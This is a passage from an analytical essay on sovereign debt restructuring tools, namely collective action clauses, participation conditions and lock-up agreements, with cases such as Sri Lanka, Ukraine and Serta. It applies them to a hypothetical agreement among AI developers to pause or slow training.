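Ecuador and Argentina were the first to use the 2014 clauses, in 2020, and both chose the two-limb vote. Both also reserved the right to decide which series to count together even after the offer had closed, which lawyers call re-designation. Ecuador's bonds contained an early version of the clause that did not forbid this. Argentina's bonds required the government to announce the voting pool in advance and keep it fixed, so Argentina asked holders to give up that protection as part of the offer.

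Creditors complained that a borrower could draw its voting pools as politicians draw electoral districts, to get the result it wants. Suppose support is 80 percent in A, 52 percent in B and 20 percent in C. The total is 576 out of 900, or 64 percent, and the two-limb vote fails. If the borrower may drop C from the pool, support rises to 556 out of 800, or 69.5 percent. The vote then passes and binds the 48 percent of B's holders who refused.

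In a related tactic, the borrower waits until the first deal has closed, then makes a second, slightly better offer to everyone, including the holders of its new bonds, and counts the votes by the single-limb method. Commentators named this tactic after Pac-Man, the video game character that eats everything in its path, and Argentina warned creditors that it might use it in future. Suppose the first deal in the example only delayed payments and left the principal unchanged. The borrower starts with the 576 who accepted and needs 675. If the better terms win over 99 of the 244 in A and B who were bound against their will, the second deal also binds the 80 in C who are still holding out.

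The new bonds include limits on both tactics that creditors negotiated. A borrower that changes the pool after the offer closes must give holders five business days to withdraw their votes, unless holders of more than two-thirds of the original pool approved the deal. It must wait at least three years to use the Pac-Man tactic, unless holders of more than 75 percent of all the bonds in the first offer accepted. The borrower in the example, with 64 percent, would have to let holders reconsider and then wait at least three years.

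The two governments also gave worse terms to creditors who were bound by the vote without accepting the deal. In Ecuador, these holders got no compensation for unpaid interest, and their bonds took on the payment terms of the new bond with the latest repayment date, 2040. Holders who expected the vote to pass therefore had a reason to vote yes even if they disliked the deal. About 98 percent accepted in Ecuador and 93 percent in Argentina. After the clauses took effect, the deals covered all of Ecuador's eligible bonds and more than 99 percent of Argentina's.

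### What the clauses have achieved

Fang and colleagues have tested the clauses most carefully. Of their 418 bonds, 143 had some form of CAC, and governments used the clause in 112 of them. Within the same restructuring, bonds with a clause ended up with holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than bonds without one. The clauses reduced holdouts by binding holders who had refused the offer, and did not noticeably change how many accepted at the start. In Belize in 2013, for example, 14 percent initially held out, and none did after the vote. The effect was large where the haircut was about 30 percent or more and close to zero for small haircuts.

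When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, each series of foreign-law bonds voted separately. Of the 35 series with collective action clauses, 18 missed their thresholds because funds had bought blocking stakes in them. Greece has since paid those holdouts in full and on time. Its domestic-law bonds avoided this problem because parliament had passed a law that let a single vote bind all their holders.

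Fang and colleagues also calculated how three restructurings would have turned out under each method, if holders had made the same initial choices.

| Restructuring | Accepted before any vote | 75% in each series | Two-limb | Single-limb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay 2003 | 91.3% | 93.8% | close to 100% | 100% |
| Argentina 2005 | 80.3% | 85.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Greece 2012, foreign-law bonds | 61% | 71% | 73% | 100%, if pooled with domestic bonds |

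(The Argentine figure is higher than the 76 percent given earlier because it covers only the bonds in their data.)

The assumption that holders would have chosen the same way has some support, since clauses made little difference to initial acceptance in the real data. But the only single-limb votes in the sample are the Greek domestic ones, and Greece set that threshold after it had largely negotiated the deal and knew what creditors thought of it. The case for single-limb voting therefore still depends more on arithmetic than on experience. In a model by the economists Pitchford and Wright, however, voting delays settlement, because creditors who know that a vote will bind them leave the bargaining to others.

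The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) covers five bond restructurings that used collective action clauses between 2020 and 2024.

| Country | Method | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Suriname | series-by-series | 92.5% and 97.3% in its two series |
| Zambia | series-by-series | 92.1% to 96.0% in its three series |
| Ghana | two-limb for 12 series, separate votes in 3 | 98.7% across the 12, and 92.4% to 98.7% in the others |
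| Ukraine | two-limb | over 97.3% overall, and at least 95% in each series |
| Sri Lanka | two-limb for 7 series, separate votes in 4 | over 96% across the 7, 96% to 99% in three others, and below 75% in the last |

The clauses do not account for all of this support. Most of the deals that Fang and colleagues studied also ended with more than 90 percent acceptance, and several of those involved no clause. The clause binds the last few percent of creditors, who could otherwise keep their old bonds and sue. Votes have not made restructurings quick, either. The eight debt restructurings in the IMF's stocktaking took 2.5 years on average, compared with 1.1 years for those between 2014 and 2020. Pitchford and Wright's model would predict this delay, but the IMF attributes it to other causes, including slow negotiations with creditor governments and more of these countries having already defaulted.

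Borrowers have adopted the 2014 clauses almost everywhere that English or New York law applies. Between June 2020 and June 2025, 98 percent of new international government bonds by value contained them. The figures exclude the euro area, which has its own version. The share of all outstanding bonds with the clauses rose from about 50 percent to 79 percent over the same period. This share rises slowly because a bond normally keeps its original terms until it matures. Only about half of the bonds without the clauses will mature in the next ten years.

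By September 2025 no government had used the single-limb vote. Fang and colleagues suggest it may still have mattered, because a creditor deciding whether to hold out in 2020 knew that Argentina or Ecuador could fall back on it. This is hard to test, since if the threat worked, neither government would have needed to use the vote.

### How Hamilton Reserve Bank blocked one Sri Lankan series

Sri Lanka defaulted in May 2022. A month later Hamilton Reserve Bank, a small Caribbean bank, sued it in New York over a bond due that year. Hamilton held roughly $250 million of the bond, which First Capital (2024), a Sri Lankan brokerage, put at about 25 percent of the series. That was about 2 percent of the $12.55 billion of bonds that Sri Lanka wanted to restructure.

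The Government of Sri Lanka (2024) launched its offer on 25 November 2024 and announced the results three weeks later. Holders of 97.86 percent of the debt had voted yes, according to Ada Derana's *Sri Lanka’s bondholders sign off on USD 12.55 billion debt overhaul* (2024). But the 2022 bond had an older clause that counted votes only within that series and required 75 percent approval. Zawya's *Sri Lanka's bondholders sign off on $12.55bln debt overhaul* reports that 73.13 percent of that series voted yes. The vote fell short by about $19 million of bonds.

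Because of Hamilton's stake, the restructuring could pass in that series only if nearly every other holder voted yes, and some didn't. A two-limb clause would have bound Hamilton, since support was above 50 percent in the series and far above 66⅔ percent overall. Hamilton avoided being bound only because the borrower and its lawyers had chosen a different clause years earlier.

Blocking the vote has not yet made Hamilton any money. The other bonds went through the exchange as planned, and the judge suspended the lawsuit until the exchange was done. In April 2025 she let Sri Lanka investigate who really owned the bonds, and The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, reported that she might dismiss the case if Hamilton did not. In March 2026 the two sides were still preparing their arguments on Hamilton's request for judgment without a trial (Fernando, 2026, *SL-HRB litigation*). The IMF found no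 other creditor lawsuit filed during a government's restructuring since 2020. The older clauses leave gaps that a holdout can use, but the one creditor known to have used one recently had still not won a judgment after nearly four years.

### Why banks did not adopt the clauses

Governments also borrow from banks and commodity traders, and changing the payment terms of those loans usually takes the consent of every lender. In 2021 and 2022 the British Treasury convened experts who wrote a model clause that would let lenders holding 75 percent of a loan's principal bind the rest. Industry bodies published the clause, but according to the IMF's contacts in the market, lenders have not adopted it.

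The IMF offers several possible reasons. No large borrower or bank went first, so any lender that accepted the clause would have had to explain an unfamiliar term to its investors. Many loans have only one lender, so a majority vote would serve no purpose. Banks were also reluctant to limit their voting power. Even if they had agreed, each clause would have covered only one loan, with no way to pool votes across several.

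Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname and Zambia had all completed their bond exchanges by September 2025, but each still had lenders who had not settled. Bondholders usually form committees, but these lenders mostly negotiate one by one, and each hesitates to sign in case another gets better terms. The problem was large in Zambia, where commercial loans came to $3.3 billion, compared with $3.9 billion of bonds.

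Makoff accepts that loans are one of the remaining gaps, along with older bonds and the lack of a reliable way to suspend lawsuits. He thinks a restructuring contains several coordination problems and that a vote solves only the one among bondholders. Governments that have lent to the same country settle their differences through diplomacy, and each group of creditors makes its concessions conditional on the others'.

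### Using majority votes to amend an AI agreement

An agreement among AI developers would need changing more often than a bond, which mostly promises fixed sums on fixed dates. Suppose five developers sign the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, in which a failed test triggers a pause, and a year later their models have outgrown the test. Four want a stricter test, but the fifth expects its next model to fail it and refuses.

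If amendments need unanimity, the fifth developer has the same power as any holder of an old New York bond. If the agreement contains the equivalent of a CAC, the other four can change the test, and the fifth has to comply because it accepted the voting procedure when it signed. Members could use the same procedure to change the list of approved evaluators, the deadline for reporting an incident or the amount of computing power at which a rule applies. Without such a procedure, an agreement would either go out of date quickly or need a new negotiation for every change.

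Such a vote still cannot bind a developer that never signed. A fund that buys a bond accepts its collective action clause, but nobody has to accept a contract to train an AI model. In Sri Lanka's restructuring, even nearly 98 percent support could not bind Hamilton, because no clause connected its bond series to the others. The signatories' vote would not bind an AI company outside the agreement either, and unlike Hamilton, that company would have no agreement of its own.

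Having developers in different countries creates a problem like the one Makoff describes. American companies might vote among themselves, but the Chinese government is unlikely to let a majority of American companies decide what a Chinese one may train. Binding developers in both countries would probably require an agreement between the governments, with each side's commitments conditional on the other's.

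The other big difference is that a bond vote largely takes effect without any action by the holders who lost. In 2020, Argentina replaced the bonds of holders who had refused, and those holders didn't need to do anything. An AI developer that loses a vote has to stop its training run itself, so the other members need a way to see whether it complies and a way to respond if it doesn't.

### What would replace principal

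Principal works well as a voting weight because it roughly measures how much each creditor stands to lose. AI developers have no single number that could serve as a voting weight and also measure what each of them stands to lose.

In the earlier example, where five developers hold 40, 30, 20, 6 and 4 percent of the group's computing power, which of them can bind the others depends heavily on how votes are weighted and what threshold is set.

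| Voting rule | Smallest group that can block a change |
|---|---|
| Weight by computing power, 75% needed | either of the two largest, alone |
| Weight by computing power, 66⅔% needed | the largest, alone |
| One vote each, 75% needed | any two, even the two smallest |
| Weight by computing power, with no member counting for more than 25 points, 66⅔% needed | one of the two largest with any other member |

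The usual bond threshold of 75 percent would give two companies a veto each, so the rule would bind only the small ones. Equal votes would let two developers with a tenth of the computing power block the other three. The cap in the last row looks best, because no company can block a change alone and the smaller three cannot impose one on the larger two. But the cap works for these five sizes and might not work a year later if those sizes change.

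Weighting votes by computing power would also give developers an unwanted incentive to build more data centres. Members could fix the weights at signing, but a company that later doubled in size would then have too few votes and a reason to leave. Revenue is easier to audit, but Google earns most of its money from things other than AI models. A score for the capability of each company's best model might be the most relevant measure, but a developer could raise or lower its score by choosing what to let evaluators test.

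Members would also have to decide which votes are independent. The IMF notes that when Barbados restructured its domestic debt in 2018, its law let the state's own National Insurance Scheme vote, which held nearly half of that debt. Greece had excluded public bodies from its vote in 2012. Google has invested in Anthropic, so if every member had an equal vote, the others might reasonably ask whether the two companies should count as one voter.

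The tactics of 2020 would carry over to an agreement between AI developers too. A majority that can admit new members could let in a few friendly small companies just before a close vote, much as a borrower picks its voting pool after seeing the results. Members could guard against this by fixing the list of voters before each proposal. Three developers that have already slowed down by private agreement could also use their votes to impose the same limit on a fourth. This resembles the Pac-Man tactic, because the three already follow the limit they are voting for.

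A rule that treats everyone alike would only partly protect a dissenter. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, might apply to every member but affect only the one with the largest computers. Argentina's 2005 offer gave all bondholders the same options, but their losses differed widely.

### Would a large developer accept losing a vote?

Bondholders mostly accepted the 2014 clauses without complaint. Studies cited by the IMF found that borrowers did not pay higher interest for including them, and one study of trading between 2014 and 2020 found that bonds with the clauses had lower yields. In normal times an investor doesn't know whether it will end up in the majority or the minority, and it gains from a clause that stops others from holding out. But investors saw the clauses differently once default was close. In Ecuador in 2020, the only bond without the 2014 clauses traded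 at a higher price than the others, probably in part because its holders could more easily block a deal.

A developer would face a similar calculation. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that a vote goes against it, *D* its loss in that case, and *G* its gain when the vote binds a rival instead. Ignoring other factors, it should accept majority voting if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qD*. If it is one of five developers and thinks each is equally likely to lose, *q* is 0.2 and it should accept as long as *D* is less than four times *G*. If it is the leader and thinks the others will usually want to slow it down, *q* might be 0.6, and it should accept only if *G* is more than 1.5 times *D*.

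This suggests that the clause is easiest to sign when nobody knows who will lead, and AI developers have a fair idea of who is ahead today. They also resemble the banks more than the bondholders, because they are few and large and none of them wants to go first. The banks' refusal is therefore better evidence of how developers would respond than the success of bond CACs, though that evidence comes from only one market.

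But the banks were considering votes on how much money they would lose. Developers could start with votes that have lower stakes and cap the losses that other votes could impose. A bondholder can lose no more than its claim, whereas a developer that agreed to be bound by any majority might lose its business. An agreement could let a 75 percent vote update a test or replace an evaluator, but require a developer's consent to pause it for longer than, say, three months. A large company might accept that, since the cap limits *D*, but it would be much less likely to let its competitors decide whether it may train its next model at all.

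The effect of even a modest clause would depend on how easily members can leave. Hamilton could not have escaped a two-limb vote by announcing that it no longer considered itself bound by the bond's terms. But a developer that may withdraw on 30 days' notice can lose a vote, give notice the same day and be free of the new rule a month later.

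## Minimum participation conditions: promises that bind only if enough others join

A developer that will not let its rivals outvote it might still promise to slow down if enough of them promise the same. Borrowers make creditors a similar offer through a minimum participation condition, under which a restructuring takes effect only if it covers a set share of the debt. If it covers less, the offer lapses and the creditors who accepted keep their old bonds. By contrast, a collective action clause binds creditors who refused.

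### Ukraine's 67 percent and Sri Lanka's 90 percent

In August 2024 Ukraine offered its bondholders new bonds with a face value of $630 for every $1,000 they held. If only a third of them had accepted, the total debt would have fallen by about 12 percent. Ukraine might then have defaulted again, and the next haircut would have applied to $630 for those who had accepted and $1,000 for everyone else. The IMF says participation conditions are meant to ease creditors' fear that low participation will leave their new bonds nearly worthless.

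The Ukrainian Ministry of Finance's *Launch of an Exchange Offer and Consent Solicitation* (2024) ruled out accepting any bonds unless the deal would exchange at least 67 percent of the total principal. Ukraine could waive most of its other terms, but not this one. A borrower gains from keeping whatever acceptances it has, so holders would have had little reason to trust a condition that Ukraine could drop on the last day. The holders were committed too, since they could withdraw an acceptance only in limited circumstances.

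That November, Sri Lanka set a higher but more flexible threshold. The Government of Sri Lanka's *Launch of a Consent Solicitation and Invitation to Exchange* (2024) required 90 percent participation and let the government lower this to as low as 80 percent. The government had to end the offer if the exchange had not happened by a final deadline in mid-January 2025.

Both conditions counted bonds that a successful majority vote would exchange, as well as bonds whose holders had agreed. This made Sri Lanka's condition harder to block. Hamilton Reserve Bank's stake was in the $1 billion series due in 2022, and the other series made up $11.55 billion of the $12.55 billion total. If the votes in the other series succeeded, the deal would cover 92 percent of the debt even if nobody in Hamilton's series accepted. Hamilton could keep its own bonds out, but it could not use the condition to block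 the whole deal.

Sri Lanka met its condition with 97.86 percent participation, according to Daily FT's *Govt. confirms 98% of ISB holders give consent for debt exchange* (2024). That figure equals the whole debt minus the part of the 2022 series whose holders refused, so it seems to include holders whom the votes bound against their will. Ukraine (2024) also announced that it had met its condition. Neither result shows how much the conditions helped, because every holder knew about them, which leaves no comparison group. Ukraine's result is also hard to interpret because it had agreed terms with some of its largest bondholders before it launched the offer.

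In the ten-creditor example, a condition requiring nine acceptances would guarantee each acceptor either at least 5.56 or its old claim back, but one holdout could still collect 10.

### Assurance contracts

Economists call a promise of this kind an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that needs a dike six feet high to stop a flood. If the others build the dike, a resident who helps gets 900 and one who stays at home gets 950. If the others do not, a resident who helps loses 100 and one who stays at home gets 0. Staying at home is better in both cases, but the motive is free-riding in the first and fear of working for nothing in the second.

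Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up. Nobody can now lose 100, but staying at home while enough others help still brings 950, compared with 900 for helping, so a selfish resident stays at home. If the mayor instead requires everyone to turn up, staying at home brings 0 and helping brings 900. The whole town may then turn up, but it may not, because a resident who expects even one neighbour to stay away has no reason to go, and that neighbour may be thinking the same.

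In Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, an organiser sets a threshold *K* and pays each signer a sum *F* if fewer than *K* people sign. If at least *K* sign, each signer pays *S* and the organiser builds something worth *V* to everyone. When *K* is the whole group and *V* is greater than *S*, signing brings *V* − *S* instead of 0 if all the others sign, and *F* instead of 0 if they don't. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever a person expects the others to do. Ukraine's offer instead included a fee of $12.50 per $1,000 for holders who accepted early, payable only if the deal succeeded.

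If *K* is smaller than the group, exactly *K* people sign and the rest benefit without contributing. The organiser can prevent this only by excluding non-signers, as a toll bridge excludes people who don't pay. Somebody must also be ready to pay *F*. The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that the expected profit grows only with the square root of the number of people if the organiser cannot tell who values the project and some people may not value it at all. That makes it hard to raise large sums from a crowd, but it matters much less for a handful of AI developers.

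### Treaties that wait for enough members

Almost all environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Countries have good reason to want such a rule. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share a resource. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) explains that early models by Barrett and others typically predicted only two or three countries would join.

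The simple model in Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, helps to show why. Suppose each of ten countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. But a country that leaves while the other nine keep cutting gets 9, so it gains by leaving. This remains true until only three members are left, each getting 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0.

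If a cut costs 9.5 instead, all ten countries have to take part to make it worthwhile, so none can leave without ending the agreement. But then each gains only 0.5. In Barrett's model, many countries can keep cooperating only when the gains from doing so are small.

Now suppose that cuts cost 2.5 again and the treaty takes effect only with eight members. Exactly eight join and get 5.5 each, while the two outsiders get 8. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) uses a model to explain why countries often agree to such a rule even when some do not intend to sign. The rule's weakness is that if one of the eight refuses, the other seven would still get 4.5 each by going ahead, so the refuser may not believe they would abandon the treaty.

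Barrett thinks a treaty needs a credible way to deter free-riders. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such mechanism.

AI developers have two advantages here. There are few of them, and in Barrett's work small groups do better. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, part of a study he wrote for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, cites the success of a fur seal treaty with only four members. Companies can also ask a court to enforce a lawful contract, which countries usually cannot do, though this advantage is much weaker between an American company and a Chinese one.

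### Five developers and two thresholds

Suppose five equally matched developers are considering a pause. If all five pause, each gets 10. If four pause, each of the four gets 4 and the outsider gets 12, because it gains customers and a lead. If fewer than four sign, nobody pauses and everyone gets 0. The table shows what one developer gets under two possible conditions.

| How many of the other four sign | All five required: it signs | All five required: it stays out | Four required: it signs | Four required: it stays out |
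|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agreement requires all five developers to sign, signing is the safe choice, because a developer never does worse by signing than by staying out. But each developer then has a veto. One might refuse because its lawyers object or because it values a lead more than these payoffs assume. It might also demand something in return, since its signature is worth 40 to the other four. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, all five sign 59 percent of the time, and at least four sign 92 percent of the time.

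If the pause requires only four signatures, no single developer can block it, but one will stay out, because a developer gets 12 by staying out when the other four sign and 10 by joining them. Each of the five would like to be the one outside. If they had to decide simultaneously without talking, each would sign with the probability *p* that makes signing and staying out equally good. Compared with staying out, signing gains 4 when exactly three others sign and loses 2 when all four others do, so 4 × 4*p*³(1 − *p*) = 2*p*⁴, which gives *p* = 8/9. The pause would take effect about 90 percent of the time, and each developer would expect about 7.5. In practice developers can watch each other, and each would try to decide last.

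Companies may also refuse a deal that leaves a rival better off than they are. In the 2015 paper's experiments, participation conditions worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some of the players, groups often deliberately blocked agreements that would have benefited their members. The five developers' position differs slightly, since a pause by all five is best for the group. But executives who would get 4 while a rival gets 12 might well block a deal too.

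Requiring all five developers to join looks better on these numbers, but it has the same weakness as the treaty with eight members. If one developer refuses, the other four can each get 4 by signing a new agreement without it. A developer that expects them to do so will refuse and wait for its 12. The condition works only if the four can convince it that they would not sign without it. That is why it was useful that Ukraine could not waive its condition, although even Ukraine could have made a new offer later.

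A payment on failure would help with a different problem, the fear that signing is pointless. A government or a charitable fund could promise to pay each developer that signs $50 million if the pause never takes effect. Under the all-five rule, at most four developers could collect, so the funder would risk at most $200 million. But a developer that opposed the pause could also sign and collect if it was confident that another would refuse.

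### Anthropic's statement and the employees' pledge

Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did resembles an assurance contract with key terms missing. It doesn't list the companies or set a threshold or deadline, and nobody is responsible for counting acceptances. A rival could read it as requiring every frontier developer to slow down or only most of them, and the example shows how much that difference matters.

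The order of events is also a problem. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's requirement that each developer verify "that the others have actually stopped", but if every developer waits for the others, none can go first. Bondholders avoid this by committing in advance and then exchanging their bonds together. Developers could similarly sign first, stop on a common date and let evaluators check within 30 days. If any developer failed the check, the others could resume, having lost about a month.

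A month before Anthropic's statement, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge for employees. Each signatory would stop working on more capable models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier developer signed. They could take unpaid leave, for example, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal left *N* and *K* to be set after a survey of what employees would accept. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies.

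The pledge means that nobody has to walk out alone, but its condition is hard to meet. The first proposed list has seven developers, including China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the pledge would not take effect if any one of them fell short. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only 21 percent of the time. A rule requiring any five of the seven would succeed 85 percent of the time, but up to two companies could then carry on at full strength.

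Within each company, the pledge has the same problem as Tabarrok's contract with a low threshold. Once *N* colleagues have signed, the next employee can benefit from the slowdown without signing and risking a job or, for many foreign staff in the United States, a visa. The pledge might therefore attract few signatures beyond *N*, and *N* people may not be enough to slow a company where AI writes most of the code. The 1,171 signatures listed on the July statement's website are a poor guide to how many employees would sign the pledge, because that statement called for government action and required nothing of its signatories. Even if the pledge fell short of *N* signatures, it would show how many employees were willing to take these risks.

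### Who belongs in the count

AI developers have no agreed total, like a country's debt, on which to base a minimum percentage, so they would probably do better to list the companies that must join. The list should depend on how long the pause lasts. If the members stop completely for three months, they don't need a developer that is six months behind to join, because it cannot overtake them in that time, but they do need it if they stop for a year.

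By this test, Chinese developers belong in a long pause but perhaps not in a short one. Requiring them to join every pause would give Beijing a veto over steps that American companies could safely take among themselves. But if they were never required, a pause could last only as long as the American lead. The agreement could start with a three-month pause once the leading American developers sign, and extend it by nine months only if named Chinese developers join.

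Open-weight developers publish their trained models for anyone to run and modify. Nobody can recall a published model, and companies outside the agreement can build on it. Counting everyone who might do so is infeasible, so the list should cover the few developers able to train a model near the frontier. The condition should also cover publication, because a member that stopped training but released its best model would pass its progress to every outsider.

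### When a condition becomes an excuse

A conditional promise costs little if its condition will probably never be met. If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and the condition has a 1 percent chance of being met, the expected cost of promising to pause is $100 million, while the company gets the good publicity immediately. A vague condition also gives the company a good pretext for not acting. *Making Markets Work Better* (Tabarrok, 2017) quotes David Hume's argument that large groups fail to build things together because "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense".

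Critics already say this about the AI companies. The essay *a frontier ai company should shut down* points out that the companies say competition prevents them from slowing down, and asks why that would change. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The article appeared within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

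Competition does not rule out every pause, however. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause model training, as Axios reported, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to do the same. A short stop after a security failure sets a company back much less than a long one, so this doesn't prove that companies are insincere when they say they need others to join. Their sincerity may be easier to judge from what they do while they wait. Without slowing its research, a company could publish which rivals must join, which tests it would accept and a date by which it would sign. A company that refuses to do even that is probably using the condition as an excuse.

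### After the condition has been met

A participation condition solves the problem of getting parties to join, but it does not stop them from defecting later. Once all five developers in the example have paused, one that secretly resumes gets 12 instead of 10. If the others find out, each still prefers 4 to 0, so they may keep pausing without it. Grabisch and colleagues note that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol after signing it and that the United States left the Paris Agreement. In their model, penalizing countries for leaving can produce a larger stable agreement. Creditors have contracts with a similar purpose, called lock-up agreements.

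Barrett argues that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, since a member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving. This argument assumes that the other members notice the cheating.

The developers could make the condition continuing, so that the pause ends for everyone if membership drops below five. If the payoffs build up evenly over a year, a defector caught after two months would collect 2 and then nothing, instead of 10. But the other four would have to end a pause still worth 4 a year to each of them, and a developer that doubts they would do so still has a reason to defect.

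## Lock-up and cooperation agreements: keeping signatories from leaving

A restructuring can take months to complete, and a creditor that has accepted the deal may leave in the meantime by selling its claim, taking a better offer or changing its mind. In a lock-up agreement, which American lawyers call a restructuring support agreement, creditors promise in advance to support an agreed restructuring. In a cooperation agreement, creditors promise each other to negotiate with the borrower only as a group. Both are meant to prevent defection, so AI developers who want a pause that members cannot quietly abandon could draw on them.

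### What a lock-up contains

The car-parts maker Marelli signed a lock-up on 11 June 2025, the day it filed for bankruptcy in the United States. Marelli's *Restructuring Support Agreement* (2025) took effect only once its owner, several other parties and the holders of at least 75 percent of its senior loans had signed. Each lender that signed then had to vote all of its claims for the bankruptcy plan and could not withdraw the vote. It also promised not to sue, try to collect its debt or look for a rival deal. If somebody proposed one, it had to tell the other signatories immediately.

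A lender could sell its claim only to a buyer who also signed the agreement, and any other sale was void. Without this rule, a lender could have escaped the agreement by selling to a fund that had not signed it. The agreement also covered any claims that a signatory bought later. Dealers, who buy loans to resell them, did not have to sign if they resold the loan within ten business days to a buyer who did.

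Many lock-ups pay a fee to creditors who sign by an early date, but the fee is usually too small to win over a committed holdout. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of full payment is above 1 − *h*, where *h* is the haircut, and a fee of *f* per unit of claim raises that threshold by *f*. With a 40 percent haircut, a 1 percent fee raises it only from 60 to 61 percent. The fee mainly affects when creditors sign, because those who already plan to accept would lose it by waiting to see what others do.

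Lock-ups also contain milestones, dates by which the borrower must reach set stages of the case. If Marelli missed one, its main lender groups could end the agreement. They could also end it if Marelli broke its promises and did not fix the breach within ten business days, or if the judge rejected the plan. Ending the agreement would cancel the lenders' votes and restore the rights they had before signing, but they would still be liable for any earlier breach.

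One lender's breach did not allow the others to leave. Marelli could end the agreement over a breach, but only for the lender responsible, as long as the remaining lenders still held at least 67 percent of the senior loans. If lenders holding exactly 75 percent of the loans had signed, those with up to 8 percent could defect without releasing anyone else. By contrast, a single rival's defection may cancel Anthropic's June promise.

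Marelli's directors kept much more freedom than its lenders. Under a term called a fiduciary out, they could refuse to take a step without breaching the agreement if they concluded, after consulting lawyers, that it would conflict with their legal duties. The term is meant to protect creditors who took no part in the negotiations, since directors of a bankrupt company owe duties to all its creditors. Marelli could also keep seeking better offers, which its lenders could not do. In return, the lenders could end the agreement if the directors used the fiduciary out.

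The signatories agreed that money would not make up for a breach. Any of them could ask a judge for specific performance, an order to carry out the promise, without proving a loss or depositing money as security. A judge does not have to grant it, but a lock-up is easy to enforce this way because the main promise is to cast a vote.

### How Serta's majority moved ahead of its minority

A borrower offers a lock-up after it has a deal that most of its creditors like. In the early 2020s, lenders began to need protection before that stage, because borrowers were offering deals to some lenders at the expense of others.

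Companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which many investors fund together, and a simple majority of the investors can change most of a loan's terms. The best-known way to exploit this power is the uptier. LSTA's *Memorandum of Amici Curiae* (2026), a court brief from lenders' trade bodies, describes a company that owes $100 million and is now worth only $50 million. Lenders holding 51 percent of the loan vote to allow new debt that ranks ahead of it, then swap their old loans for $50 million of the new debt. This raises the value of their claims from about $25.5 million to $50 million and reduces the value of the other lenders' claims from $24.5 million to nothing.

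If ten lenders held equal shares of that loan, any six could do the deal. Each of the six would end up with about $8.3 million, compared with $5 million each if all ten stayed together. A lender who expects the deal to go ahead has to hurry to be one of the six. Unlike holdouts, who gain at the expense of the creditors who accept, the creditors who accept an uptier gain at the expense of those left out. The 2014 bond clauses guard against this by requiring a uniform offer in a single-limb vote.

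Serta Simmons, a mattress maker, had a loan agreement that seemed to rule out an uptier. According to ABI's *Fifth Circuit Bans Uptier Financings for Violating the Principle of Ratable Treatment*, the 2016 agreement required Serta to share repayments proportionally among its lenders, and changing that rule generally took the consent of every affected lender. But one exception let Serta buy back loans through an "open market purchase", a term the agreement did not define.

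In 2020 some of Serta's lenders lent it another $200 million, which ranked first for repayment, and exchanged $1.2 billion of old loans for $875 million of new debt that ranked second. A bare majority voted to permit the deal and labelled the exchange an open market purchase. Serta also promised to cover any losses the participating lenders suffered as a result, which suggests that they expected a lawsuit. Serta went bankrupt in 2023. The participating lenders recovered about 79.5 percent of their claims and the others about 1.5 percent, according to *An Overview of the Use of Cooperation Agreements Among Lenders* (Waldner, 2025).

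The bankruptcy court ruled for Serta, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that decision on 31 December 2024. Judge Andrew Oldham held that an open market purchase has to take place on the secondary market, where investors trade existing loans, whereas Serta had negotiated privately with lenders of its choice. He sent the excluded lenders' breach of contract claims back to the lower court and added that they had "a strong case".

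Uptiers are still possible after the ruling, despite the word "bans" in ABI's headline. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* notes that the ruling binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit. On the same day, as Waldner points out, a New York appeals court approved a similar deal by the telecoms company Mitel, whose loan agreement let it "purchase" its loans at any time and did not mention an open market. Borrowers can avoid the Serta ruling by leaving the words "open market" out of their loan agreements.

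### Cooperation agreements among lenders

A borrower can usually replace a lender that demands stricter loan terms, because many investors compete for each new loan. Suing afterwards is slow and uncertain. Many lenders have therefore contracted with each other while the borrower was still deciding whom to approach.

Lenders sign a cooperation agreement among themselves, without the borrower and usually before there is a deal. Each member promises not to negotiate or make a deal with the borrower unless members holding a set share of the group's debt approve. That share is commonly between 50 and 75 percent, and often two-thirds. Octus' *Anatomy of a Co-Op* says that agreements typically take effect when holders of 50.1 percent of a loan have signed. The borrower usually needs a majority for an uptier, so it then has to deal with the group. A steering committee of large lenders negotiates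 with the borrower through shared lawyers and bankers.

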